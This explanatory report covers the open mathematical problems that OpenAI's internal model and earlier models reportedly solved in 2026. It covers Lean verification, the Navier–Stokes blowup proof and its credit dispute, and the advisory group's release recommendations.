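# The Open Mathematical Problems Solved by OpenAI's Internal Model in September 2026

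## Open problems, computer-checked proofs and what AI had solved by August 2026

OpenAI's internal model is an unreleased AI system that the company began training on 28 August 2026. In under six weeks it produced full or partial answers to several hundred open problems in mathematics. OpenAI announced more than 100 of these on 21 September, naming only one, and published manuscripts on 372 results on 6 October. The value of the results depends on which problems they answer and whether the proofs are correct.

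### Open problems and conjectures

An open problem is a precisely stated mathematical question to which nobody has published an answer. Many open problems are conjectures, statements that mathematicians have proposed as true but not proved. A conjecture can be false even when the evidence for it looks overwhelming. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it equals 1,681, which is 41 × 41. A single case like this, called a counterexample, disproves a general statement, however many other cases support it.

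A full proof has to cover every case. For example, n² + n is even for every whole number n because it equals n × (n + 1), and one of two neighbouring whole numbers is always even, which makes their product even. A proof that covered only even values of n would settle a special case, meaning the problem with an added condition. Special cases can take years of work and can be valuable, but they leave the original question open.

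Some problems are famous because of a prize. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems since 24 May 2000, as the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted when the internal model resolved one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Others are well known because of who posed them, such as the many hundreds of questions from the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996), who attached cash prizes to some. The mathematician Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős's questions listed 652 as open in August 2026, according to *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom). Specialists also collect questions in surveys and problem books. Many more questions appear at the end of research papers, where perhaps a handful of people ever read them.

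Age alone is therefore a poor measure of a problem's difficulty, because it doesn't show how many people have tried to solve it. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Noga Alon of Princeton, in remarks published by OpenAI (2026), thought it fair to say that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about that problem, so eighty years of failure are evidence that it is hard. Other problems have received far less attention. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes a self-described insider in AI mathematics who joked that when AI solves a problem in the insider's own field, it has merely beaten "dan", the only person to have tried seriously in the last decade.

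Epoch AI met the same difficulty with its *FrontierMath* list of open problems, and restricted the list to questions that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. It still later dropped one, a question about hypergraphs, after deciding it was not notable enough.

### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematicians normally check a proof by reading it, and readers miss gaps. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step. For example, it can check a proof that n² + n is even for every whole number n.

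The author first needs exact definitions. A number m is even, for example, if there is a whole number k with m = k + k. Lean's shared library, Mathlib, already contains this definition and many others. The author then writes the theorem in Lean, which is called the formal statement: `theorem even_sq_add (n : ℕ) : Even (n ^ 2 + n)`. It means that n² + n is even for every natural number n.

The author, human or machine, then writes the proof. Authors mostly use tactics, commands that each carry out a stretch of reasoning, such as splitting the problem into the cases "n even" and "n odd". Each tactic produces a long, fully explicit proof in Lean's underlying logic. Finally, a small program called the kernel, which only checks such explicit proofs, checks the result. Lean's developers point out that a bug in a tactic cannot make a false theorem pass, because the kernel inspects whatever the tactic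 produced. A complete proof that the kernel has accepted is called a Lean certificate.

An author can cheat in Lean by writing `sorry` in place of a missing step or by declaring a false statement as a new axiom. A single command reveals both by listing every axiom a theorem depends on; a sound proof uses at most three standard ones. Lean's developers count unreviewed AI output among proofs from untrusted authors, for which their reference manual recommends a stricter procedure. A trusted person writes a challenge file that contains the formal statement without a proof. A tool called Comparator then checks whether the submitted theorem matches that statement exactly, including all the definitions it uses, and runs the proof through several kernels written independently by different programmers.

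A certificate guarantees that the formal statement follows from the definitions and the axioms. Technical failures, such as a bug that affects every kernel at once, are possible but unlikely. The practical weak point is the translation of the original question into a formal statement. *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's checklist for people who announce proofs, warns about a complicated statement that is named `TheRiemannHypothesis` but is not the Riemann hypothesis. It also warns about redefining the natural numbers and then proving something that only looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof may be flawless in both cases, so a person who knows the field has to compare the formal statement, and every definition behind it, with the original question.

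That is usually far less work than reading the proof. The reader still has to judge whether the theorem is new or interesting, and to understand why the argument works.

Epoch AI describes writing the certificate as essentially a separate project on top of the mathematics, and warns that it may take enormous effort even for a system that has already found the proof. So a missing certificate is only weak evidence that a proof is wrong.

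### The unit distance conjecture, May 2026

Early in 2026, AI systems were still unreliable at research mathematics. In a test called First Proof, a group of mathematicians set ten research questions and withheld their solutions. Scientific American reported that when the organisers tried the questions on AI models, the models wrote confident proofs for all ten, but only two were correct. A nearly identical proof already existed for one of those two.

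On 20 May OpenAI announced that one of its unreleased models, a predecessor of the internal model, had disproved Erdős's conjecture about unit distances. The conjecture concerns u(n), the largest possible number of pairs at distance 1 among n points. A square grid with spacing 1 gives about 2n pairs, since each point has four nearest neighbours and every pair involves two points. Rescaling the grid can give more. The number 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so a point well inside the grid has 16 others at distance √65, counting all signs and orders. Shrinking the grid so that √65 becomes 1 therefore gives about 8n unit pairs.

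With larger grids and better-chosen numbers, Erdős reached n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for a constant C. The term C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no construction could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount.

The model's proof refutes the conjecture by showing that, for infinitely many values of n, n points can be arranged with at least n^(1+δ) unit pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin of Princeton showed that δ can be 0.014. Because the conjecture concerns growth, the proof had to supply an infinite family of arrangements rather than a single one. The gain is small at ordinary sizes. For a million points, the factor n^0.014 is only about 1.2.

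The proof starts from Erdős's own construction, which uses the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi with i² = −1, each of which marks a grid point. Among these numbers, 5 factors as (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 as (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Combining the factors in different ways gives different points at the same distance from the origin: (2 + i)(3 + 2i) is 4 + 7i, while (2 + i)(3 − 2i) is 8 − i. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with more complicated number systems whose richer symmetries yield many more unit distances. It used infinite class field towers and Golod–Shafarevich theory to show that suitable systems exist. Algebraic number theorists knew these tools well, but nobody had expected them to matter for points in a plane.

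Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper. The Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote, in commentary that OpenAI had solicited, that no earlier AI proof had come close to the standard for publication in a top journal, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*. Bloom was more measured, answering "a moderated yes" when asked whether mathematicians now understood discrete geometry better. The true growth rate of u(n) remained unknown because the proof did not improve the best upper bound, which is on the order of n^(4/3) and dates from 1984.

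### Ten results on 1 August

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented the next batch, ten results from an internal version of Astra, the model family that OpenAI released in early September as GPT-6 Astra. Astra is weaker than the internal model that this report covers, which did not exist at the time.

| Problem | What Astra's proof establishes |
|---|---|
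| Sphere packing | A lower ceiling on how densely equal balls can fill high-dimensional space |
| Binary and spherical codes | Exponentially better limits on how many code words can keep a given distance from one another |
| Non-sofic groups | Some groups cannot be approximated by finite ones in the sense called "sofic" |
| Connes's rigidity conjecture | False: certain groups are not uniquely determined by their von Neumann algebras |
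| Arithmetic circuits | Computing the permanent, a relative of the determinant, takes more operations than earlier proofs had shown |
| Quantum parallel repetition | In any two-player quantum game that the players cannot win with certainty, the chance of winning every copy played at once falls exponentially |
| Closest vector problem | Finding even a roughly nearest lattice point is hard, up to a polynomial factor |
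| Ehrhart's volume conjecture | The largest volume, in every dimension, of a convex body whose centroid is its only interior lattice point |
| Multicolour Ramsey numbers | The network size that forces a one-coloured triangle grows faster than exponentially in the number of colours |
| Extremal graph theory | Answers to two Erdős problems on how many links a network can have while avoiding given patterns |

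Some of these results close a question, while others, such as the sphere-packing and circuit results, improve a bound but leave the final answer open. The quantum result completes earlier partial progress. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the computer scientist Henry Yuen recalled proving in 2016 that the winning chance falls at a polynomial rate. Proving an exponential rate remained one of his favourite problems, and a month before the announcement he had tried GPT-5.5 on it with little success. Astra's argument starts where his paper stopped. Yuen presumed the argument was correct because of the Lean proof, but expected to need time to understand it.

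Quartz (2026) reported that the release consisted of a 249-page manuscript and Lean files with no `sorry`. According to *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a blog post by the company noze, the files rest on Lean's three standard axioms and list twelve main formal statements. A sceptical reader therefore had twelve statements to compare with the original problems. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Bloom, who had helped verify the May proof, ranked the new results above it.

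OpenAI first described the problems as having seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, but had to change that wording. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University pointed out that the sphere-packing proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper he had co-written, and accused the company of effectively plagiarising it. The key step for non-sofic groups combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, thought that OpenAI's mathematicians had tried in good faith to credit those ideas and blamed the publicity. The dispute does not affect the theorems' validity, but OpenAI's first wording did not indicate that Astra's proofs for at least two of the ten problems relied on ideas published between 2016 and 2019.

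Reports of the cost differ by a factor of ten. Willison (2026), in a blog note that shares OpenAI's title, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, gave it as under $2,000 for each problem. OpenAI wrote that the tokens (the units of text by which AI companies charge) needed to find solutions to "these problems" would cost roughly $2,000 in total. SiliconANGLE and Scientific American also read this as the total for all ten, so the cost is about $200 each. The figure uses the prices of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and excludes the cost of writing up the solutions.

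It also doesn't mention failed attempts. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success, though without spending much on any of them. On 23 August, the number theorist Frank Calegari, blogging as Persiflage (2026), passed on a rumour in *OpenAI, updated* that the team had tried something like 500 problems to get its ten solutions, which would be a success rate of 2 per cent. Calegari did not know how much of an insider his source was, but he found the number plausible. A reader replied with another rumour, that OpenAI had plenty of unreleased results, in which case the success rate would be higher.

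Within a day of the announcement, Levent Alpoge had Fable, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, solve five of the ten problems. He had already used Fable to disprove the Jacobian conjecture about polynomial maps. By his account, he gave it a generic prompt and no internet access. Part of Astra's apparent lead therefore came from OpenAI having posed these problems to it, although Alpoge had the advantage of knowing which problems a model could solve.

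Adamczewski and Bloom tested the released GPT-6 Astra on 68 open Erdős problems, which they chose for interest and difficulty. The model had to prove or disprove each problem in Lean on a budget of $300 per problem. It solved two, or 3 per cent. The internal model later produced results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026).

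## Navier–Stokes, the first result: 1 to 8 September

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published the internal model's first result, a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. The question was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, only one of which had been solved before.

### The equations and the question

For a fluid of constant density, the Navier–Stokes equations are

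∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f  and  ∇ · u = 0.

- u(x, t) is the velocity of the fluid at the point x and the time t. It has three components, one for each direction of space.
- ∂u/∂t is the rate at which the velocity changes at a fixed point.
- (u · ∇)u is the further change that a parcel of fluid undergoes because it moves to a place where the velocity is different.
- p(x, t) is the pressure, and −∇p is the push from high pressure towards low pressure.
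- ν is the viscosity, the fluid's internal friction, and is a positive number. Δu measures how the velocity at a point differs from the velocity around it, so νΔu drags each parcel towards the speed of its neighbours.
- f(x, t) is an external force, such as gravity.

The first equation is Newton's law F = ma for a small parcel of fluid, with the acceleration on the left and the forces on the right. The second means that as much fluid enters every small region as leaves it.

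The difficulty comes from the term (u · ∇)u, in which the velocity multiplies its own rate of change, so that fast flow can make itself faster. A much simpler equation, dy/dt = y², shows the danger. If y starts at 1, the solution is 1/(1 − t), which grows without bound as t approaches 1. Mathematicians call this blowup, and the place and time where it happens a singularity. Viscosity counteracts blowup by smoothing out differences in velocity. The open question was whether viscosity always prevents blowup in three dimensions.

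Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote the official description of the problem, *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, in 2000. Mathematicians already knew that two-dimensional flow stays smooth forever, and that three-dimensional flow stays smooth for at least a short time, and forever if it starts gently enough. In 1934 Jean Leray had proved that weak solutions, which need not be smooth, always exist, but nobody could show whether they stay smooth.

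A real fluid cannot move infinitely fast, so blowup would mean that the equations stop describing the fluid at that point. The equations treat a fluid as continuous, but fluids consist of molecules. For that reason, Quanta Magazine expected no immediate practical consequences from a singularity in *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

### The four official alternatives

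Fefferman asked for a proof of any one of four statements, to give "reasonable leeway to solvers while retaining the heart of the problem".

| Statement | Where the fluid is | External force | What the solver must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All of three-dimensional space | None | Every smooth starting velocity leads to a flow that stays smooth forever |
| B | Space in which the flow repeats in every unit cube | None | The same as A |
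| C | All of three-dimensional space | Smooth, chosen by the solver | For some starting velocity and force, no flow stays smooth forever |
| D | Space in which the flow repeats in every unit cube | Smooth, chosen by the solver | The same as C |

A smooth function can be differentiated any number of times. In A and C, the flow's kinetic energy must also stay bounded, and the starting velocity and the force must fade quickly enough at large distances.

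A and C could both be true, since unforced flow might always stay smooth even if some force can make a flow lose its smoothness. The internal model proved C, and D follows from the same construction. It showed that for every positive viscosity, there is a smooth force, acting in a bounded region for a limited time, that takes a fluid from rest to unbounded speed at time t = 1 while the total kinetic energy stays bounded. A and B remain open.

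### How the proof works

Any incompressible flow u and any pressure p satisfy the first equation if the force f is chosen to balance the other terms. But if the flow blows up, f normally becomes infinite too. The task is to design a flow whose speed goes to infinity while the other terms cancel precisely enough to keep f smooth. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, a 166-page manuscript, does this with a vortex that has three zones.

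In the core, fluid spirals inward and escapes up and down along the axis. The fluid carries its angular momentum inward, so it spins faster as it approaches the axis, although viscosity reduces this gain. If τ = 1 − t is the time left before the singularity, the radius of the core shrinks like τ^(1/2) and its height like τ^(1/2 − h), where h is a fixed number between 0 and 1/100. The core therefore becomes more and more slender. The fluid's speed there grows like τ^(−1/2 − h).

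The energy nevertheless stays finite, because the core shrinks fast enough. Its volume is of the order τ^(3/2 − h) and the square of its speed is of the order τ^(−1 − 2h), so its energy is of the order τ^(1/2 − 3h). If h is 0.005, for example, then as τ falls from 1 to 0.000001, the speed grows about a thousandfold and the energy of the core falls to roughly a thousandth of what it was, ignoring constant factors.

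Far from the axis, the fluid only circles around it, more slowly at larger distances and at the same speed at every height. Viscosity spreads its velocity outwards as heat spreads through metal. This outer flow solves the equations exactly with no external force.

The difficulty arises in the annulus, OpenAI's name for the ring-shaped zone between the core and the outer flow. Joining the two flows there leaves a force that becomes infinite at t = 1. The proof rewrites this force as a shortage of momentum transport, meaning that something has to carry the right amounts of angular and vertical momentum across the annulus to sustain the vortex.

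Small, rapidly oscillating pulses carry the angular momentum. Their velocity averages to zero around each ring, but the momentum they transport does not. Where a pulse pushes fluid outward, it makes that fluid circle faster than its surroundings, and where it pulls fluid inward, it makes that fluid circle more slowly, so both movements shift angular momentum outward. In the same way, a cosine wave averages to 0 although its square averages to 1/2.

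Transport depends on the square of the pulse's strength, so making a pulse stronger or weaker can never reverse the direction of transport. The proof uses two families of pulses, each with its own ratio of angular to vertical momentum. Together they can supply any mixture with positive weights, but no others. Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren of Fudan University have rewritten the proof for human readers and claim no original mathematics of their own. They explain in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026) that the restriction to positive weights governs the design of the whole vortex, because the vortex's missing transport has to fall strictly inside the range that the two families can cover. The companion *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026) constructs a vortex that meets this condition.

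The pulses must also arise from the motion of the fluid, since adding them at full strength would need an infinite force. An exponentially small external force starts each pulse, which then grows by drawing energy from shear, the difference in speed between neighbouring layers of the vortex. The shear also shortens the pulse's waves, and viscosity damps shorter waves more strongly, so the pulse eventually dies away. Finer and briefer pulses take over as the core shrinks. OpenAI's vortex is slightly asymmetric between top and bottom because, with perfect symmetry, the shear could not amplify pulses near the middle plane.

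The pulses cancel only the largest part of the unwanted force. The proof then repeats a cycle of corrections, each of which removes the main remaining errors and creates smaller ones. A number that measures how quickly the remaining force fades near the singularity starts at 1/5 and rises by 1/10 with each cycle. Adding up infinitely many corrections leaves a force that fades faster than any power of the shrinking scale, so it is smooth even at the singularity.

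In its last two steps, the proof cuts the flow off smoothly so that it starts from rest and stays inside a bounded region. It then shows that any other smooth flow with the same force, the same start and bounded energy must match this one until t = 1. So no such flow can stay smooth forever, which proves statement C. Because the flow fits inside a bounded region, one can also place it in a box and repeat the box, which proves D.

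OpenAI released a Lean certificate with the manuscript. According to its repository, OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the formal statements cover both C and D for every positive viscosity. The argument is long, and even Lei and Ren's *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026), released in November, runs to more than 110 pages.

### From a rumour to a proof in four days

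The internal model was still in training when it found the proof, eight days after training began on 28 August. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), its researchers heard rumours on Tuesday 1 September that two Millennium Prize Problems had been solved, and decided to try the new model on all the open ones, including P versus NP and the Riemann hypothesis. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the team had not expected the model to solve any of them, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

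The staff divided the agents into groups whose members could communicate with each other, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Some groups received statements A and B, and others C and D. The groups also received easier problems, including whether solutions of the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations with ν = 0, can blow up without an external force. Nearly 100 agents proved in about 50 hours that they can. Earlier proofs of blowup had relied on a force, on a starting velocity that was not fully smooth, or on a boundary such as the wall of a cylinder. The Euler question carries no prize, but Fefferman had called it open and very important too.

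OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. It also switched them to a further trained version of the model when one became available. Staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026), the OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts compared the team to a bumblebee cross-pollinating the groups. The successful group, which ran about 10,000 agents at once, had received ideas from other groups in this way.

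The agents reached the proof on Saturday 5 September, about 88 hours after the first of them started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify the Lean certificate. The model did the mathematics, but people chose the problems, decided where to concentrate the computing power and passed ideas between groups. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the result a milestone and pointed out that OpenAI's paper acknowledges collaboration between mathematicians and AI models.

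The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages on Navier–Stokes and produced about 130 billion output tokens, out of some 300 billion for all the problems. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine. In an outside estimate, Willison (2026) calculated in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, Navier–Stokes accounts for $6.5 million, more than 30,000 times the roughly $200 that each of August's ten results cost. The true figure could differ considerably, because the internal model has no public price.

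### The loophole

Two weeks after the announcement, Howlett reported in Scientific American (*Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*) that many specialists found the result less interesting than it first appeared. They had wanted to know whether a fluid can blow up through its own motion, with no external force. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago agreed that the Clay Institute's problem was settled, but said, "The most important problem is unsolved."

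Statement C permits a force, so the proof answers the official question. Fefferman had offered both C and D to every solver since 2000, and OpenAI's staff gave them to some of the agents at the outset, so Howlett's claim that the model had found and exploited a loophole overstates the model's role. Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that he was thrilled.

Diego Córdoba, of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid, defended the use of a force on the physical grounds that every fluid we know of is subject to one. Gravity acts on every fluid, but the force in the proof is nothing like gravity. It has to start an endless series of ever finer pulses, each in the right place at the right moment. But the blowup doesn't come from the force being large, since the force fades to zero near the singularity and the pulses get their energy from the vortex.

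On 17 September three mathematicians posted a proof that the blowup disappears once the force is removed, as Howlett reported. OpenAI's method therefore cannot be extended to the unforced problem without a completely new idea, but unforced flow might still blow up in another way. Terence Tao of UCLA thought so when he discussed the work of OpenAI's rivals in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* on his blog. He wrote that mathematicians now widely expected blowup to be possible without a force.

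*Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* (2026) shows that every smooth force has others arbitrarily close to it that cause blowup, provided the difference between forces is measured in a sufficiently weak sense. The proof starts from an ordinary smooth flow, stills the fluid in a tiny region and inserts a rescaled copy of OpenAI's vortex there, which can be done with as small a change to the force as one likes. The result is false for measures at or above an exact threshold of strictness.

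### The dispute with Buckmaster and Alpöge

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had used Fable to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, had proved that solutions of the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth external force. This is not a Millennium problem, so the rumour that had prompted OpenAI's effort, that the two had solved one, was wrong.

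Buckmaster and Alpöge built on the work of Córdoba and his former student Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent several years constructing blowups from infinitely many layers of flow. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa could make solutions of the Euler equations blow up, but only with a rough force. Buckmaster and Alpöge set out to make the force smooth. They worked for nearly a year as private collaborators, using Codex and Anthropic's Claude. They made the breakthrough on 15 August and had a Lean-checked proof by 22 August. Shortly before midnight on 7 September, they published their results in a hurry, apologising for the quality of the writing. OpenAI made its announcement about twelve hours later.

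The two sides had spoken on 6 September, after OpenAI had verified its own proof. OpenAI says it offered a joint announcement that would recognise the pair's priority, because it still believed they had solved Navier–Stokes. But Buckmaster alleged that Bubeck had pushed to remove Alpöge as an author because Alpöge works for Anthropic, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). When Buckmaster threatened to make the conversations public, Bubeck allegedly replied, "Why would you ruin your career?"

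Buckmaster and Alpöge had put all their drafts into Codex. Buckmaster's more serious question was whether OpenAI had trained the internal model on those sessions or given it access to them. By his account, OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data. He asked again about training and got no answer. He stressed that he was not accusing anyone.

OpenAI responded in its announcement that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen any of the pair's work before publication, and that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It said it was unlikely that data from the pair's use of its products, with identifying details removed, had helped to improve its models, but it could not rule this out. Axios reported that OpenAI does not train on enterprise customers' inputs by default, while users of personal ChatGPT accounts have to opt out.

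The proofs themselves are evidence against copying. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* said that the Navier–Stokes proof appeared to follow a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the approaches looked different, and Lei and Ren's later expert account supports him. They write that Buckmaster and Alpöge amplify finer and finer layers, each with the help of the flow built so far, while OpenAI's pulses supply the momentum that a single collapsing vortex lacks. Both constructions use a smooth external force, but OpenAI's Euler proof uses none.

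None of this settles the question about training. The breakthrough of 15 August came 13 days before OpenAI began training the internal model, so the drafts existed early enough to be in the training data. A model could also have learned from them that a smooth force was a promising route without copying the construction. OpenAI offered to show the pair its prompts, but these would not reveal what was in the training data. In any case, OpenAI acknowledges that it started the project after hearing the rumour. Willison wondered whether knowing that an unpublished solution exists could now lead a company to spend millions of dollars trying to get there first.

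The two sides are closer to agreement on priority. OpenAI recognises that Buckmaster and Alpöge got the forced Euler result first, and claims Navier–Stokes for itself. The question about the training data remains unanswered.

### The prize

The Clay Mathematics Institute has not awarded the prize, and its rules prevent it from doing so soon. *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) requires publication in a refereed journal or a comparable outlet, at least two years of scrutiny after that, and general acceptance among mathematicians. Posting a manuscript on OpenAI's website does not start the two-year period. Even if a journal published the proof before the end of 2026, the earliest possible award would be in late 2028.

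OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the money. The institute accepts no direct submissions anyway and chooses which published solutions to consider. Its rules treat proofs of breakdown and proofs of smoothness alike, so the choice of statement C is no obstacle. They also allow it to include earlier researchers in an award if the solution depends crucially on their published insights. Fefferman called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story, but it is doubtful that this rule would help them. OpenAI's pulses work differently from their layers, and the section on previous work in its Navier–Stokes paper does not mention them.

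## The announcement of more than 100 solved problems: 21 September

On 21 September, thirteen days after publishing the Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI announced that the internal model had also resolved "more than 100 long-standing open problems across most areas of mathematics". The claim was one sentence in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, a post about a new group of outside mathematicians. Training had begun 24 days earlier, so the model had resolved an average of more than four problems a day.

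OpenAI did not name any of the problems, publish any proofs, or say how many problems the model had tried. Nobody outside the company could therefore tell how hard the problems were, whether "resolved" included special cases, or how old a problem had to be to count as long-standing. In August, Stephen Miller could challenge OpenAI's description of the sphere-packing result because he could read the proof, but critics could not check the September claims in this way.

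OpenAI wrote that the pace of progress had surprised its mathematicians and led to internal discussions about how best to inform the field so that it could prepare and adapt. That is a reason to make the announcement early, but a doctoral student working on an open problem in late September could not find out whether OpenAI had already solved it.

### The chart and the 45 per cent figure

As evidence of the pace, OpenAI linked to a chart on its Navier–Stokes page of 8 September. The chart compares the internal model with GPT-6 Astra on open mathematical problems. Yicai's *OpenAI内部模型88小时暴力攻克千禧年数学难题* (2026), a short item from a Chinese business news outlet, described the problems only as a selected set. The internal model's best pass rate was close to 48 per cent, nearly three times Astra's best, so Astra's best was a little over 16 per cent.

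These percentages depend heavily on the selection of problems. Astra had solved only 3 per cent of Adamczewski and Bloom's Erdős problems, where each solution required a Lean proof. So either OpenAI's selection was easier for Astra, or Astra had more computing time or faced a less strict check. Open problems have no answer key, so a pass rate is only as reliable as the person or system that judged the answers. The ratio between the two models' scores is more informative than either score, if OpenAI tested both in the same way. It suggests a large gain in ability within weeks, and OpenAI wrote on the same page that the internal model was still improving.

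Leech and colleagues give another success rate, 45 per cent, which they attribute to OpenAI's "earlier announcement" and contrast with October's 9 per cent (372 results from about 4,000 problems). Their source is a post on X by the mathematician Elliot Glazer from 23 September, two days after the announcement. It is unclear what the 45 per cent was a percentage of. It may refer to a selected test set like the one in the chart, since 45 is close to 48. If it was instead the share of all problems that the model had tried by then, more than 100 solutions would imply at least about 220 attempts.

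In both cases, the 45 per cent would apply to a different and probably much smaller collection of problems than the 4,000, so the lower figure in October does not suggest that the model had become weaker. But anyone who took 45 per cent as the model's chance of solving a typical open problem would have overestimated it about fivefold, judging by October's collection.

### How the advisory group came about

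By late September, nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a statement that called on AI companies, among others, to address the problems AI was causing in the field. OpenAI responded by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board. The mathematicians preferred an independent group, OpenAI agreed, and they invited others to join. The group, abbreviated AGMAI, published *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) as a guest post on Terence Tao's blog on the same day as OpenAI's claim.

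The nine members work across much of mathematics, and three of them (Gowers, Hairer and Witten) have won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in the subject.

| Member | Institution | Main field |
|---|---|---|
| François Charles | École normale supérieure, Paris | Algebraic geometry |
| Camillo De Lellis | Institute for Advanced Study; Gran Sasso Science Institute | Geometric analysis and fluid equations |
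| Timothy Gowers | Collège de France; Cambridge | Combinatorics |
| Martin Hairer | EPFL, Lausanne; Imperial College London | Equations with random terms |
| Nikhil Srivastava | Berkeley; Simons Institute | Theoretical computer science |
| Ulrike Tillmann | Oxford; Isaac Newton Institute | Topology |
| Ravi Vakil | Stanford | Algebraic geometry |
| Edward Witten | Institute for Advanced Study | Mathematical physics |
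| Melanie Matchett Wood | Harvard | Number theory |

Independence suited the members' aim of working in the interest of mathematics as a whole. AGMAI offers advice to any AI company whose models are likely to affect the field, and a board belonging to OpenAI could hardly have advised OpenAI's competitors. The group publishes its recommendations. Its members are unpaid, and the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton provides technical, legal and communications support. AGMAI has no power over any company's decisions and leaves responsibility for them with the company.

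The group's first task was to advise OpenAI on how to release "a large number of significant results" that, in the group's words, OpenAI "report have been produced by their internal model". The group was not vouching for the results, so its creation added no evidence that the 100 proofs were correct or that the problems were important.

### Why Martin Hairer joined

The announcement caused so much speculation that one member explained himself publicly the next day. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) wrote that only the nine members take part in the group's conversations and that, apart from confidentiality requirements, they had signed nothing that limits what they may say in public or whom they may consult.

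Hairer acknowledged that nine people cannot represent the range of opinion among mathematicians, and that any recommendation they made would upset many of their colleagues. He also said that AI companies could ignore the advice, or use it for publicity with far greater resources than the group had.

He joined anyway, mainly because he thought the companies were damaging scientific standards by publishing important results on their own websites with "abject levels of scholarship" and little effort at presentation. He argued that if mathematicians refused to explain how to do better when a company asked, they could not complain afterwards. He also thought a refusal would give OpenAI easy publicity, because the company could portray mathematicians as out-of-touch luddites. And he thought it would be hypocritical to back a statement demanding that companies act and then turn down the first chance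 to communicate with them.

Jerome Buzzi, replying to the post as a colleague, doubted that advising AI companies was useful at all. He wrote that if they had had the slightest interest in academic standards, they could easily have hired mathematicians to help them. He has a point, since OpenAI already employed mathematicians and the standards were not secret. But the company could not, on its own, produce a public standard that other mathematicians would take seriously. Once the group had published one, anybody could compare OpenAI's next release with it.

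### The recommendations of 29 September

The group asked mathematicians how a company should release results responsibly, using OpenAI's announcement without details as the example. It received more than 600 replies in about a week. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) reports that "a clear plurality" of respondents, meaning the largest group but possibly less than half, supported the recommendations. Because respondents chose whether to take part, the survey shows what the most engaged mathematicians wanted and is not a representative poll.

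The recommendations start from the norm among mathematicians that anyone who publishes a paper should understand its argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for it. AI has made this norm easy to break, because a person can now prompt a model and receive a proof they can neither follow nor check. If a mathematician fully understands an AI-generated proof, the group wants them to take the usual route of a preprint, peer review and talks. Its more detailed advice concerns proofs that nobody understands yet.

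For each of these, the company should publish the name of the model, the prompts, at least a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated computing cost. Prompts can contain part of a solution, as they did for Navier–Stokes, where they included the Euler proof and ideas from other groups of agents. The cost shows how much work each result took. August's ten results had cost less than $2,000 each, and Navier–Stokes had cost several million dollars. On 21 September, nobody outside OpenAI knew where in that range the new results fell.

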